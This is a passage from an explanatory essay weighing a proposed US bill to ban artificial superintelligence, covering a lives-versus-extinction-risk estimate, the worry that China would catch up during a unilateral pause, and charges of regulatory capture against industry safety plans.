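A rough calculation shows how much depends on that figure. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths and a treaty delayed it by ten years. The delay would then lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive now, waiting would save more lives if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, a delay that removed a tenth of it would be enough, but if the risk is 0.5%, even removing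 all of it would not be. This calculation assumes that AI tools could prevent none of those deaths during the delay, so it overstates the harm of waiting.

The second objection is that rival countries won't stop. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This is a serious problem for the bill, which would require the government to pursue an international ban but start the American pause at once. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill partly for this reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus wants a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country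 goes too far.

Casar answers that no other industry gets to set its own limits on risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry about China. A better answer is that winning the race is worthless if the winner can't control the result. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want a treaty, but not necessarily a reason to stop before one exists.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. The danger is real, because safety rules often have fixed costs. If testing and inspections cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, but a new company might have to close. Amodei's rules are for leading laboratories, though, so a start-up with a small model should escape most of them. The charge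 fits OpenAI's plan better, because the companies would agree among themselves on limits that would also apply to companies that entered the market later.

The pause proposed in the bill would hurt the leading companies first. Some of their employees support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.
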